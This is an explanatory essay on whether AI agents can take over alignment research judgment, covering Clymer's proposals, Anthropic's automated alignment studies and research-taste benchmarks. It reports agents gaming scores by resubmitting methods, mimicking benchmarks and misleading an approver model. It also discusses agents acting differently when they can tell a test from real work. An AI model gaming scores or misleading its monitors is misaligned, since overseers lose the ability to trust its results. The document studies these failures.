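A more basic objection is that people can't teach judgment they don't have. Joshua Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, calls this "garbage-in, garbage-out" and attributes it to Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two alignment researchers critical of the plan. As he summarises it, people want AI's help because they don't know how to make powerful AI safe, so agents trained on human grades will learn to repeat human mistakes in polished form.

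Grading research is usually easier than producing it, but perhaps only slightly. Clymer's example is a 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about how quickly AI would take off. Both made reasonable points, and many people couldn't tell who was right. People grading automated alignment research might have the same difficulty.

Clymer replies that graders can recognise a good way of finding an answer without knowing the answer. He compares them to the sweepers in curling, who brush the ice to keep a stone on course but never place it on the target. He wants agents that can improve their beliefs as well as the best human researchers and report what they find as faithfully as top experts do. His proposed training, which he calls "training for truth-seeking", would go roughly like this:

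1. Developers give agents research questions and grade how they respond to evidence and whether they notice the important uncertainties.
2. They choose questions on which the graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether to legalise guns.
3. They train several agents under slightly different conditions, to form a "parliament of advisors".
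4. They put an important question to the advisors, such as whether to release a model. The advisors do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, then give a combined answer.

Before relying on the agents' advice, developers could withhold everything written after 2020 from the training data. They could then check whether the agents forecast later events better than people do, or discover the main results that researchers later found.

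The agents' advice would only have to be better than the conclusions people would reach alone. As a baseline, Clymer suggests training agents to imitate the most reasonable people from across the ideological range and letting them research and debate for a long time. If the imitation is faithful, he argues, trusting the agents is at least as good as trusting those people.

Training for truth-seeking makes the most sense for agents that are already trying to do their job. Clymer concedes that an agent aiming for approval would seem to seek the truth in training, then stop when doing so no longer earned approval. Developers would therefore have to rule out serious misalignment first, near the point where agents match human researchers.

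Critics who replied to the post thought honest agents might fail too. One defined "slop" as work with subtle flaws that is hard to tell from good work. Clymer answered that agents could learn to find such flaws if people can identify them, but his critics were worried about the flaws people can't identify. Grading the reasoning could also reward agents for convincingly pretending to be open-minded, and it takes time and expertise to tell this from real open-mindedness.

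Another reply was that an agent may behave differently on test questions that people can already grade than on original research, if it can tell which it is working on. Hiding the difference would mean restricting what the agent knows, perhaps so severely that it would be a poor research assistant.

One participant questioned whether agents need such good judgment to be useful. The participant thought that agents with no interesting ideas might still speed up safety work five to ten times if they could do week-long machine learning tasks and were cheap and fast enough. On this view, people would need good judgment from agents only if they wanted to defer to them. By the earlier speed-up formula, a speed-up that large would require people to spend at most 10 to 20 per cent of the work's original time on judgment, even if the agents' part took no time. A critic replied that understanding intelligence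 well enough to align it probably doesn't consist mostly of week-long machine learning tasks. The two disagreed about whether alignment research can rely mostly on ordinary experiments, without a deep theory. If it can, developers could wait longer before training judgment into agents.

### Training on easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues agree that agents will need to do the hard, fuzzy parts of alignment research well. They don't think ordinary human feedback can teach them to, because people approve of wrong answers on these tasks. They examine two other ways to train agents and find unsolved problems in both.

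One approach is to train the agent on an easier task and rely on the skill generalising to a harder one. Suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't reliably grade such designs, but they can train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, where the right answer is on record. Once it predicts well, they ask it to design new experiments. To make good predictions, the agent may have had to learn what drives models' behaviour, which would help it design a good test.

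But the agent may have learned only how models behave on those tests. If the tests count a true but misleading answer as honest, the agent has to do the same to predict their results, and its own experiments could repeat the mistake. Developers would have trouble noticing, because checking whether its prediction skill carried over to designing experiments means grading its designs. If they could do that reliably, they could have trained the agent on designs from the start.

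Some people expect agents to pick up this kind of judgment as developers train them on a wider range of checkable tasks. Models already write well, for instance, although good writing has no exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues don't find this example convincing because people can recognise good writing, so their feedback teaches it directly. Models' success at writing therefore doesn't show that skills will carry over to tasks that people misjudge.

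They see two ways to make generalisation more trustworthy. Researchers could understand it well enough to predict when a skill will carry over, and results like those from Carlsmith's graded physics problems might help. Or researchers could find a better way to evaluate the hard task itself.

### Splitting hard judgments into parts

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise work they couldn't evaluate unaided. In the version most relevant here, developers break a hard question into smaller ones, have people judge those, and combine the judgments into an answer to the original question. They can use that answer to train an agent, or to check whether an agent trained on easier tasks has learned the harder one. In a debate, for example, the human judge may need to examine only the step on which the argument depends.

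Bowkis and colleagues give two reasons why this may fail in alignment research. One is that some of the smaller questions still need judgment. To decide whether the next system is safe, someone might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to that system. Experts may disagree, and a mistake would affect every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

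The answers may also be related, as with the ten studies that shared a flaw. Debate treats a claim like a proof, which holds if every step holds, so it has no good way to combine probabilities that depend on one another.

Choosing a research direction may be even harder to split into parts. The value of another study of flattery depends on what the laboratory already knows about flattery and what other topics it is neglecting, so adding up separate project scores could produce a poor programme.

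Researchers could test both methods on problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-specialists supervise tasks that experts can grade, and using research finished after a model's training data ends. Older models would be useful for the second approach because more finished research is new to them. In one proposed test, an agent would receive a finished project's notes, code and meeting records up to some point, and researchers would compare how it continued with how people would. This comes close to testing judgment directly, although people would still have chosen the problem.

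### Speeding up conceptual work

Cotton-Barratt sees little need to hurry the automation of alignment experiments, because it requires much the same abilities as automated capabilities research, which companies are already building. Conceptual research lacks a clear signal of progress, so he suggests some ways to help it along:

- collecting good training data
- building software around current or future models that gets better conceptual work out of them
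- finding ways to extract more signal from existing data on conceptual research
- building benchmarks for conceptual ability, or at least identifying good ideas for them

Developers could start on most of these now. The benchmarks would probably be the most useful, because AI companies are good at improving whatever they can measure. They would also be the easiest to get wrong. If experts graded the answers, a model could raise its score by learning the experts' habits, and the companies could mistake the higher score for good judgment.

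Cotton-Barratt calls speeding up this work "somewhat fraught" because it could contribute to dangerous technologies, but thinks it is probably good overall. The risk may be larger for judgment than for other conceptual skills. An agent that can tell which alignment experiments are worth running can probably also tell which capabilities experiments are, at least in some cases. If human choices are holding back both kinds of research, training agents to choose experiments well could speed up both.

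### Keeping the agenda human

Even if agents learned to choose well, people might have reasons to keep setting the research agenda. In *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026), the philosopher Donal Khosrowi discusses AI systems that predict discoveries or recommend questions to scientists. One of them, SciMuse, generated 4,400 research ideas, and a panel of 110 research group leaders rated nearly a quarter of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. Khosrowi, who writes about science in general, has four concerns about giving such systems a role in setting its direction.

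The first is performativity, which means that a prediction can change what it predicts. If forecasters predict that a bank will run short of money, customers may withdraw their savings and cause the shortage. Suppose a laboratory asks a model to rank ten research directions and funds the top three. Only those three will produce results, so the ranking will look good even if it was poor.

Developers can avoid this by testing a system on past research, which its predictions couldn't have influenced, but they mainly learn whether the system can predict what people chose to do. This weakens Clymer's test with post-2020 data, since an agent that rediscovered five years of alignment research might also have reproduced the field's neglect of some problems. Khosrowi calls for experiments on how recommendations affect research. A laboratory could, for example, fund a few low-ranked directions at random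 and compare the results, though it might wait years to learn which had mattered.

Khosrowi is also concerned that nobody knows exactly what these systems are predicting. A system that learns which topics scientists will connect next also learns who has funding and who works with whom. A topic may be popular for those reasons without being worth pursuing. Ratings of interest have a similar weakness, as does Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which measures agreement with experienced researchers. In alignment, a system trained on published papers would probably favour problems that already have benchmarks, because those are easier to publish on.

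His third concern is that the systems may be good at combining familiar ideas but poor at finding new ways to think about a problem. If many scientists used the same few systems, their research could become more alike, and they might drop good projects that only people would have thought of. But he also describes a system for materials science and medicine that looks for promising hypotheses people are unlikely to consider, so AI systems don't have to be this cautious.

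The last concern is about values. Choosing a problem means deciding what matters, and agents may be bad at working out what people value. A more principled objection is that a discovery is significant only if people played the right part in deciding that it is. On that view, no amount of skill would qualify an agent to set the goals of research. Khosrowi reports this position without endorsing it.

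The principled objection is the only one of these that would still hold if agents chose well and people could verify that they did. It applies to only part of the agenda, though, because what people care about partly determines whether flattery or sabotage does more harm, but not whether a certain tool detects lies. The objection therefore gives people a reason to decide which harms matter, and much less reason to choose the methods.

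People could therefore set the goals and let agents recommend research that serves them, but Khosrowi doubts that this would work so neatly. Most existing systems don't let users specify values, although Google's AI co-scientist, which takes detailed research goals, may be an exception. Scientists in a hurry to publish might also accept recommendations without thinking about the values behind them. People often discover what they value during the research, as happened when work on machine learning raised questions about fairness that nobody had settled beforehand. If people had already handed over the agenda, the agents would have kept pursuing the original goals.

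## Who chose the questions in automated alignment projects

In the two automated alignment studies that Anthropic published in 2026, people chose the problem and the measure of success before any agent started. Claude agents then worked for days without step-by-step instructions and beat the human results that the researchers had collected for comparison. The agents made many of the later decisions, such as which method to try next and what to train on. How much credit they deserve depends partly on how much people had narrowed those decisions in advance.

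### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In the April study, Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem, in which a strong student model learns from a weaker teacher model. The teacher stands in for people, and the student stands in for a future system too capable for people to supervise fully. Both were small public models, so a training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the student had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. It learned from the teacher's choices and never saw the correct ones.

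The agents tried to raise the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ideal student − teacher)

The ideal student is the same strong model trained on correct answers. If the teacher picks the better reply 60 per cent of the time and the ideal student 80 per cent, a student that reaches 75 per cent has recovered 0.75 of the gap between them.

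Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best method recovered 0.23. The nine agents recovered 0.97 in five days. The agents worked about 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The two scores come from different kinds of work, since the two people were adjusting other researchers' methods to provide a baseline, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were therefore using the test questions to choose between methods, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. They tried limiting the number of submissions, but the agents budgeted them more carefully unless the limit was extremely tight.

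Before the search began, human researchers picked two models with a large gap between them and built sets of chat, maths and code tasks. They tried to remove patterns that would give away the answers. For code, they included equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty, so that an agent couldn't guess from the difficulty. The agents still found shortcuts in the maths and code tasks, so the researchers had them search on the chat task only and kept maths and code for testing the finished methods. An agent would have had no reason to make that decision, because the shortcuts raised its score.

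Within the chat task, the agents needed very little direction. Wen and colleagues first tried a fixed routine in which agents proposed an idea, planned it, wrote the code, ran a small test and then trained in full. Agents following the routine rushed into full training even when an idea rested on an untested assumption. When agents organised their own work, they tested the assumption with a small experiment first and went on only if it held. These observations come from development runs, not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that agents can choose sensible sub-questions once someone has given them the main question.

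The agents devised the methods themselves. One method trained the student on the half of the examples that the teacher was surest about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments, and recovered 0.68 of the gap. Another kept the examples whose labels best fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar texts, and recovered 0.75. Wen and colleagues found most of the ideas simple and intuitive, but describe the second as "alien".

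### Whether the April methods worked elsewhere

The researchers tested two of the methods from the chat task on maths and code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code, which was double the human baseline for code. The second method recovered 0.75 on maths but worsened results on code. That method relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before any training, which were much weaker for code than for maths.

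When the agents' method was tried on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, its best version improved the score by only half a point. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had recovered 0.78 on the chat task. If Wen and colleagues are right, nobody has yet tried the 0.97 method at that scale.

The method Anthropic tried estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, partly from which reply the strong model prefers. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels, possibly because the simple scoring made the model choose A or B without reasoning first. The researchers had also decided which method to take forward, so the disappointing result may reflect that decision as much as the quality of the agents' ideas.

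### Who wrote the starting directions

One agent's starting direction was to use tools for looking inside the model, and another's was to consider giving some training examples more weight than others. Anthropic writes in its summary that "we prompted each one", so the researchers supplied these directions. They probably wrote them too, since Wen and colleagues contrast the directions with specific ideas they had Claude generate in advance. Claude's ideas worked less well, partly because they leaned towards a few familiar approaches and partly because many that sounded principled did not work.

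Anthropic reports that a second team of nine, which started without suggestions, still recovered almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.69. That is roughly 70 per cent of the score of the team that received hints, and the short list of hints seems to account for most of the rest. If so, writing nine hints would be time very well spent, although whoever writes them has to know which kinds of method are worth trying. Each score comes from a single team, so some of the difference could be luck.

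### Ten failures and thirty human ideas

In the August study, Chen and colleagues gave agents ten alignment failures to fix, one at a time. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each for up to 48 hours. People chose the failures, three to five benchmarks for each one, the models to repair, and the checks on general ability. They also banned methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or trained on benchmark data. The agents chose the training methods and built the training data.

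The best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

But a higher leaderboard score didn't always mean a safer model. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues took four methods from different places on the leaderboard and tested each with the Petri audit, which rated behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winning method 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. So the agents had made most of the measurable progress by the middle of the leaderboard, and further search added little or nothing.

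Four methods per failure are too few to show whether progress stops there. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or that models this small may not get much safer. A person who saw the audit might decide to build a better benchmark or move to a larger model. The agents saw only the benchmark scores, which were still rising.

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The recruits averaged 2.5 years' experience. Each had up to eight hours per idea to propose a training method under the same rules as the agents. They could use AI tools to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each submission before the researchers accepted it. The researchers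 collected 30 ideas and trained models with each one three times.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had submitted ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

Anthropic's summary highlights that, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 per cent. But the 85 per cent is the average of the best results from several runs, while the 20 per cent is the average of six people's ideas. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human one, which would put the best human idea at about 60 to 70 per cent, depending on how Anthropic calculated the difference. On that comparison,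 the agents still did better, but by much less than the averages suggest.

### What the human comparison can show

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, mainly because the human researchers wrote a proposal without seeing any results and couldn't revise it. An agent could read its score, change the method and try again for two days. The study therefore shows that an agent's search beats a person's first proposal, but it doesn't show what the same person would achieve with two days of feedback.

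The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by about five points, the best score would be about 13 points too high through luck alone. The audits and the tests on larger models reduce this problem, since luck on the benchmarks wouldn't carry over to them, but the comparison with human ideas uses the benchmark scores.

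Anthropic paid the human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. The difference is smaller for a whole project, since a full run of five agents for 48 hours costs up to $960, against $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The agent costs exclude GPUs, and neither figure includes the time people spent choosing and checking the benchmarks. However, a team of agents had typically used only about $130 of model time when it overtook the best human idea.

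The people in the sample may not have been the strongest available either. Researchers at the leading laboratories might have more time, better resources and stronger incentives, as Chen and colleagues note. In their view, the results support a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

### How people's limits shaped the agents' methods

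Agents chose the methods in the August study, but from a range that people had set. Only a few methods used reinforcement learning, for example, because each had one GPU for half an hour. Chen and colleagues tested how much such limits matter by repeating the search for a fix for flattery under tighter rules:

| What the agents could change | Share of gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on existing public data only | 6.0 per cent |
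| Ordinary training, with any data they could construct | 4.5 per cent |
| The same, plus a penalty for drifting from a chosen reference model | 18.7 per cent |
| Anything the main study allowed | 26.4 per cent |

Ordinary training teaches a model to reproduce example answers. The team of agents limited to ordinary training on data they made themselves proposed the most methods and came last. When the researchers allowed one more type of training, the agents switched to it at once, and 84 per cent of their acceptable methods used it. Each row comes from one search, so the order of the bottom two scores could easily be chance, but the difference between 4.5 and 26.4 per cent is large. The people who write the rules can therefore influence the result more than the agents do by searching longer.

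People also decided when to stop, and that decision is hard to get right even with hindsight. In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues gave twelve agents a week to reduce ten failures at once in a 72-billion-parameter model. The agents found their best method on the fourth day, then spent the last 80 hours on 112 submissions that produced nothing better, with 96 GPUs available. A director might have stopped the run early and saved about 7,700 GPU-hours. But another twelve agents did the same with a 32-billion-parameter model, and their best score rose from 18.25 after three days to 21.61 on the last day. Stopping that run after three days would have lowered its final score by about a sixth.

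### A weaker Claude repairing a stronger one

In the main experiments, a strong model repaired much weaker ones. Developers who want each generation of AI to help align the next need weaker models to repair stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial training that included alignment material, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

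People decided more of the details here than in the other experiments. The agent had to reduce all ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse. Petri audits replaced the public benchmarks. To limit the resources each attempt needed, the researchers let the agent create training data but not change the training method.

In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used around 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public data, and closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72 per cent of the gap. Anthropic describes the agent's solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

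That is impressive, but the comparison is biased in the agent's favour. The agent chose its solution using the same audit that produced the 65 per cent figure, and the audit covers only the ten failures. Anthropic's usual training also has to cover many other kinds of behaviour, which would take more examples with any method. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether the improvement would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a model like this might well go through before release.

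The experiment is a mild test of a weaker model aligning a stronger one. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the Opus version 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The agent also did not have to work out what might be wrong with its stronger successor, because people had already listed the failures to look for.

### Why human directions helped only in April

The researchers' hints helped the agents in April. In August, Chen and colleagues ran 30 teams that each started from one idea from an experienced researcher and 30 that chose their own starting point, all on the same failures and models, and the two groups did about equally well. Luck may explain part of the difference between the April and August results, but there are better explanations.

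The shared survey that every August agent read contained much human research. Before each search, four other agents compiled it, covering the failure's causes, the usual ways of measuring it and the existing fixes. They described each method in enough detail for another agent to reproduce it. Even a team without a human idea could therefore start from the best published ones, and being given a human idea added one more. Chen and colleagues state that their experiment "does not test whether human ideas help", only whether it matters who picks the first idea.

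A small experiment on flattery suggests that the survey helped. Without internet access, agents with a survey closed 29.4 per cent of the gap, and agents without one closed 20.7 per cent. However, agents with both a survey and internet access closed only 23.3 per cent, probably because these single runs vary so much.

The April hints pointed nine agents in nine directions, whereas in the main August comparison all five agents on a team got the same idea. The August comparison tested whether that idea was better than what the agents would have picked, but it didn't make them explore different directions.

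In Chen and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, giving each agent on a team a different human idea added only a little variety, and only briefly. These teams began as varied as if they had divided their attempts equally among nearly four families of method, compared with about three for teams sharing one idea. By the second half of the run, the equivalent figure was little more than one for every type of team. In April, by contrast, the assigned directions kept the agents' methods varied.

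The August set-up may have made agents converge more strongly. Each agent began every attempt in a fresh session and read the leaderboard before choosing a method, so it kept seeing what was winning. Its instructions also allowed it to abandon the human idea after a fair try.

Finally, the problems differed. The published methods that people tuned in April recovered only 0.23 of the gap, so an agent that stuck to familiar approaches was likely to miss a better one. For a well-studied failure like deception, the familiar approach was already good. People's suggestions may help most when the obvious approach is poor. If so, they should help more with new alignment problems than with the ten in the August study, though confirming this would take an experiment on a new problem.

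### How often agents gamed the score

After each August run, a monitoring model checked the agents' records for signs of cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious case in full. Chen and colleagues report 39 confirmed cases among 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent), or about four for each failure. In two-thirds of the cases, agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. About a quarter involved training data made to resemble the benchmark, and about a fifth involved misleading the model that approved proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group.

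Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers reported none of them as a winning method. The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the monitor relied largely on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but doesn't assume it would do so with future models.

The April researchers didn't publish how often entries gamed the score, but Anthropic reports that they detected and disqualified the ones that did. Wen and colleagues write that none of the researchers had predicted the particular tricks, and that agents found new ones after each fix. So people who choose a measure in advance may have to keep repairing it while the agents work.

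### Who made each decision

The table sets out who made the main decisions in the April study and in the three parts of the August one.

| Project | Problem | Measure | Data | Methods | Stopping point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, weak-to-strong training | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers; agents could select from it or reweight it | Agents, from directions the researchers assigned | Unclear; agents finished at different times | Researchers |
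| Chen and colleagues, ten failures separately | Researchers | Researchers, mainly using public benchmarks | Researchers chose the tests; agents built the training data | Agents, within the researchers' limits | Researchers' rule: 48 hours, or earlier if progress stopped | Researchers |
| Chen and colleagues, ten failures together | Researchers | Researchers, using Petri with extra checks | Petri's auditor invented the test conversations; agents built the training data | Agents, within the researchers' limits | Researchers: seven days | Researchers |
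| Chen and colleagues, early Opus 4.8 | Researchers | Researchers, using Petri with extra checks | Petri's auditor invented the test conversations; the agent built the training data | Researchers; the agent could change only the data | Unclear; about 60 hours | Researchers |

People chose the problem and the measure in every row. Agents had the most freedom in choosing methods, but people still set the limits or suggested where to start. The last column is less clear-cut than it looks, because agents analysed their own results and shared what they had learned with one another. But people decided what to claim in public, and in both studies they claimed less than readers might have concluded from the scores alone.

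The long runs at Arcadia Impact followed a similar pattern, with researchers setting both the aim and the score.

The auditor agent in Petri comes closest to choosing a question. For each failure, it receives an instruction describing the kind of behaviour to look for, then invents a situation that might provoke it. To test for jailbreaks, for example, it has to think of a new way to disguise a harmful request. This takes some imagination, and a good scenario could reveal something unexpected. But the instruction specifies the failure, and a judge model rates each reply on a written scale. If the auditor came across a different and more worrying behaviour, it could not add it to the list of failures.

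Agents also raised smaller questions during the August runs. One agent working on flattery updated the shared survey with research on how to train a model without making it forget its general abilities. Nobody had assigned it that topic, but it had an obvious reason to look into it because the researchers rejected any method that damaged those abilities too much. Finding an obstacle to its assigned goal was useful, but very different from deciding that flattery was the wrong failure to work on.

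No agent in these projects chose its own alignment problem, so the projects don't show whether agents would choose well or badly. The researchers picked problems that a program could score. Anthropic, for example, describes weak-to-strong training as "unusually well-suited to automation". Choosing such problems let the researchers measure what the agents achieved, but a person had to settle the question first.

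The studies are also too similar to represent the field. Both came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both. Another group may have let an agent choose the research question, perhaps without publishing the result, although METR found no sign of a leading laboratory leaving its research agenda to agents.

Unlike the agents, the human researchers in the August study could work on whichever of the ten failures they felt most confident of fixing, and they left three alone. A future study could give agents the same choice and then let them propose an eleventh failure. Researchers could judge the proposal by building a benchmark for that failure and checking whether the next model had it.

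## Whether AI models can pick good alignment research proposals

An agent that proposed an eleventh failure would also have to judge whether that failure was worth studying. Between July and October 2026, researchers published several tests of this kind of judgment. The tests differ mainly in what they count as the right answer, which can be what experienced researchers prefer, what a research team did next after writing a paper, or the result of running the experiment. None of the tests followed rival alignment projects for long enough to learn which were worth doing.

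### Turning researchers' preferences into a test

TASTE, the benchmark of paired proposals, most directly tests whether models can pick good proposals. Baig and colleagues started from 93 project proposals that staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, in which one or two fellows spend four months on a project. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and inferred a question that might have prompted it, such as why defences against prompt injection do well in tests but fail in real use. The team discarded vague questions and added some of its own, ending with 45.

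For each question, Claude wrote 80 proposals. A model grader cut these to 20, and a Claude agent, with some human feedback, chose three. The agent favoured proposals that resembled human ones, and the team thought this made the selection better but less original. This left 135 proposals.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (something a full-time alignment researcher might propose). Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, at first working alone. When two researchers each had a preference between the same two proposals, they agreed 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

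The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement with researchers outside the pair was 49 per cent afterwards. But agreement was 68 per cent for preferences that a researcher reported strong confidence in after the discussion. Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 17 per cent of them someone had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent someone didn't know about earlier work, both of which a colleague can correct. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, and 21 per cent from giving different weight to importance, novelty and ease.

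For the benchmark, the team kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs covering 50 proposals. In each pair, the proposal the confident researcher preferred counts as the correct answer.

The 77 per cent estimate for human accuracy comes from comparing those answers with the scores of researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the confident researcher. Often no single researcher had scored both proposals, so the comparison combined scores from different people. A stricter comparison, using only people who scored both, gives 83 per cent but covers just 50 pairs, according to Baig and colleagues' summary.

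### Scores close to chance

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored about 52 per cent on average. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro worst, at 41 per cent. Some of the strongest models for agentic work did poorly, including Claude Opus 5 (51 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol (48 per cent).

With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. If 19 people answered 92 questions by tossing coins, the best would typically score about 60 per cent and the worst about 40, which almost exactly matches the range of the models' scores. The comparison is rough because the pairs share proposals and the models have similar tendencies, but the top score on its own is still weak evidence of skill.

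Fable 5 probably has some skill, because its score rose from 48 per cent at the lowest reasoning effort to 60 per cent at the highest. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, and no other model tested improved in both settings. It also scored 62 per cent after the team removed the four proposals that appeared most often. However, the main test asked models to predict a particular researcher's scores. When the team asked for the models' own judgment instead, Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, scored 62 per cent, apparently because it did well on the proposals that appeared most often.

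Fable 5 got 69 per cent of pairs right when the two proposals answered different questions (74 pairs), but only 31 per cent when they answered the same question (18 pairs). Baig and colleagues found that models tended to choose whichever proposal answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised five models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 points. The team sees this as a reason to think that future models could match people. But the 69 per cent score covers only part of the benchmark, and Fable 5 scored 61 per cent on the same pairs with the questions hidden.

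Models also seem to notice qualities that they don't use when choosing proposals. The team asked five of them which proposal in each pair was more novel. Their answers matched the researchers' preferences fairly well, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. But for most of these models, novelty had almost no relation to which proposal they preferred. They mostly preferred the one they considered more important, and their judgments of importance had little relation to the researchers' preferences.

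### What agreement with researchers can show

A high score on TASTE would show that a model can predict which proposals a few researchers clearly prefer. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers and another 27, so about 70 per cent of the answers reflect two people's preferences. Others checked those preferences, but they came from the same two organisations, which both support AI safety research, and might share the same blind spots.

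The benchmark also leaves out most of the difficult choices. On ordinary pairs, where researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, a model could do about as well as a second researcher by guessing. The 77 per cent figure applies only to the pairs left after the team removed those on which nobody had a strong view. A laboratory choosing between two decent proposals will usually face the kind of difficult choice that was removed.

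Having a model write the proposals also narrowed their range. Researchers gave only 14 per cent of them a 4 or 5, so the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can tell a weak proposal from a passable one. It contains few ideas as good as an experienced researcher's best. All the proposals are for short empirical projects, and they were modelled on human proposals from only three areas of safety research.

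Most importantly, nobody carried out the projects, so a researcher's preference could be wrong. Kanke describes a case from language research in which experts rated model-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the models' advantage disappeared when Si and colleagues had researchers carry out some of the ideas. A model with better judgment than the ten researchers would lose marks on TASTE whenever it disagreed with them. But such a model would be unlikely to disagree with confident researchers half the time, so near-chance scores are still evidence against delegating these choices to models now.

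### Choosing among experiments that somebody ran

Kanke's October 2026 study, *rTaste*, avoids part of this problem by also running the losing proposals. It gave six models seven new papers on language technology, which were not selected for alignment. For each paper, each model worked once alone and once as a team of copies. Each time, it proposed five small experiments inspired by the paper, predicted whether each would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them. Another model then tried to run each experiment on one GPU in at most 45 minutes.

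The models proposed 415 experiments, and all but three produced a result. Three AI auditors judged whether each experiment was sound and how valuable it was, and two other AI judges searched for earlier work. Together, they rated 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. On one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, both alone and in teams.

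The agents' rankings added little. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick from five. But that was only 3 points better than the experiment the agent had written first, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8 points worse to 15 points better. The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

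The agents ranked experiments largely in the order they had written them, and they tended to write the obvious ones first. Their top choices were also more likely to pass the thresholds than their last choices (47 per cent against 29 per cent). An agent with a limited budget might therefore spend it confirming what most researchers already expected.

The agents' predictions were somewhat better than their rankings. Kanke measured the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, against 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often such experiments passed. A fresh copy of the same model, which had read only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well as the agent that had designed the proposals, so that agent's extra reading and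 searching gave it no measurable advantage.

These results come closer to testing research judgment than TASTE's do, but models did all the judging. Two of the three auditors were models the study was also testing, and the auditors knew an experiment's results when they judged its value. The auditors gave higher ranks to obvious follow-ups and to experiments that had passed, which the agents also favoured, so the 38 per cent may partly reflect shared preferences. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so they may have ranked them less carefully than they would have with a real budget. No people did the same task.

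### Judgment after the first result

Another way to test research judgment is to hide part of a finished paper and see whether a model can suggest the missing experiments. A July 2026 LessWrong post, *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, did this with four alignment papers from 2026. Seven models received each paper's main finding and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments, and a judge model checked whether any matched the experiments in the paper.

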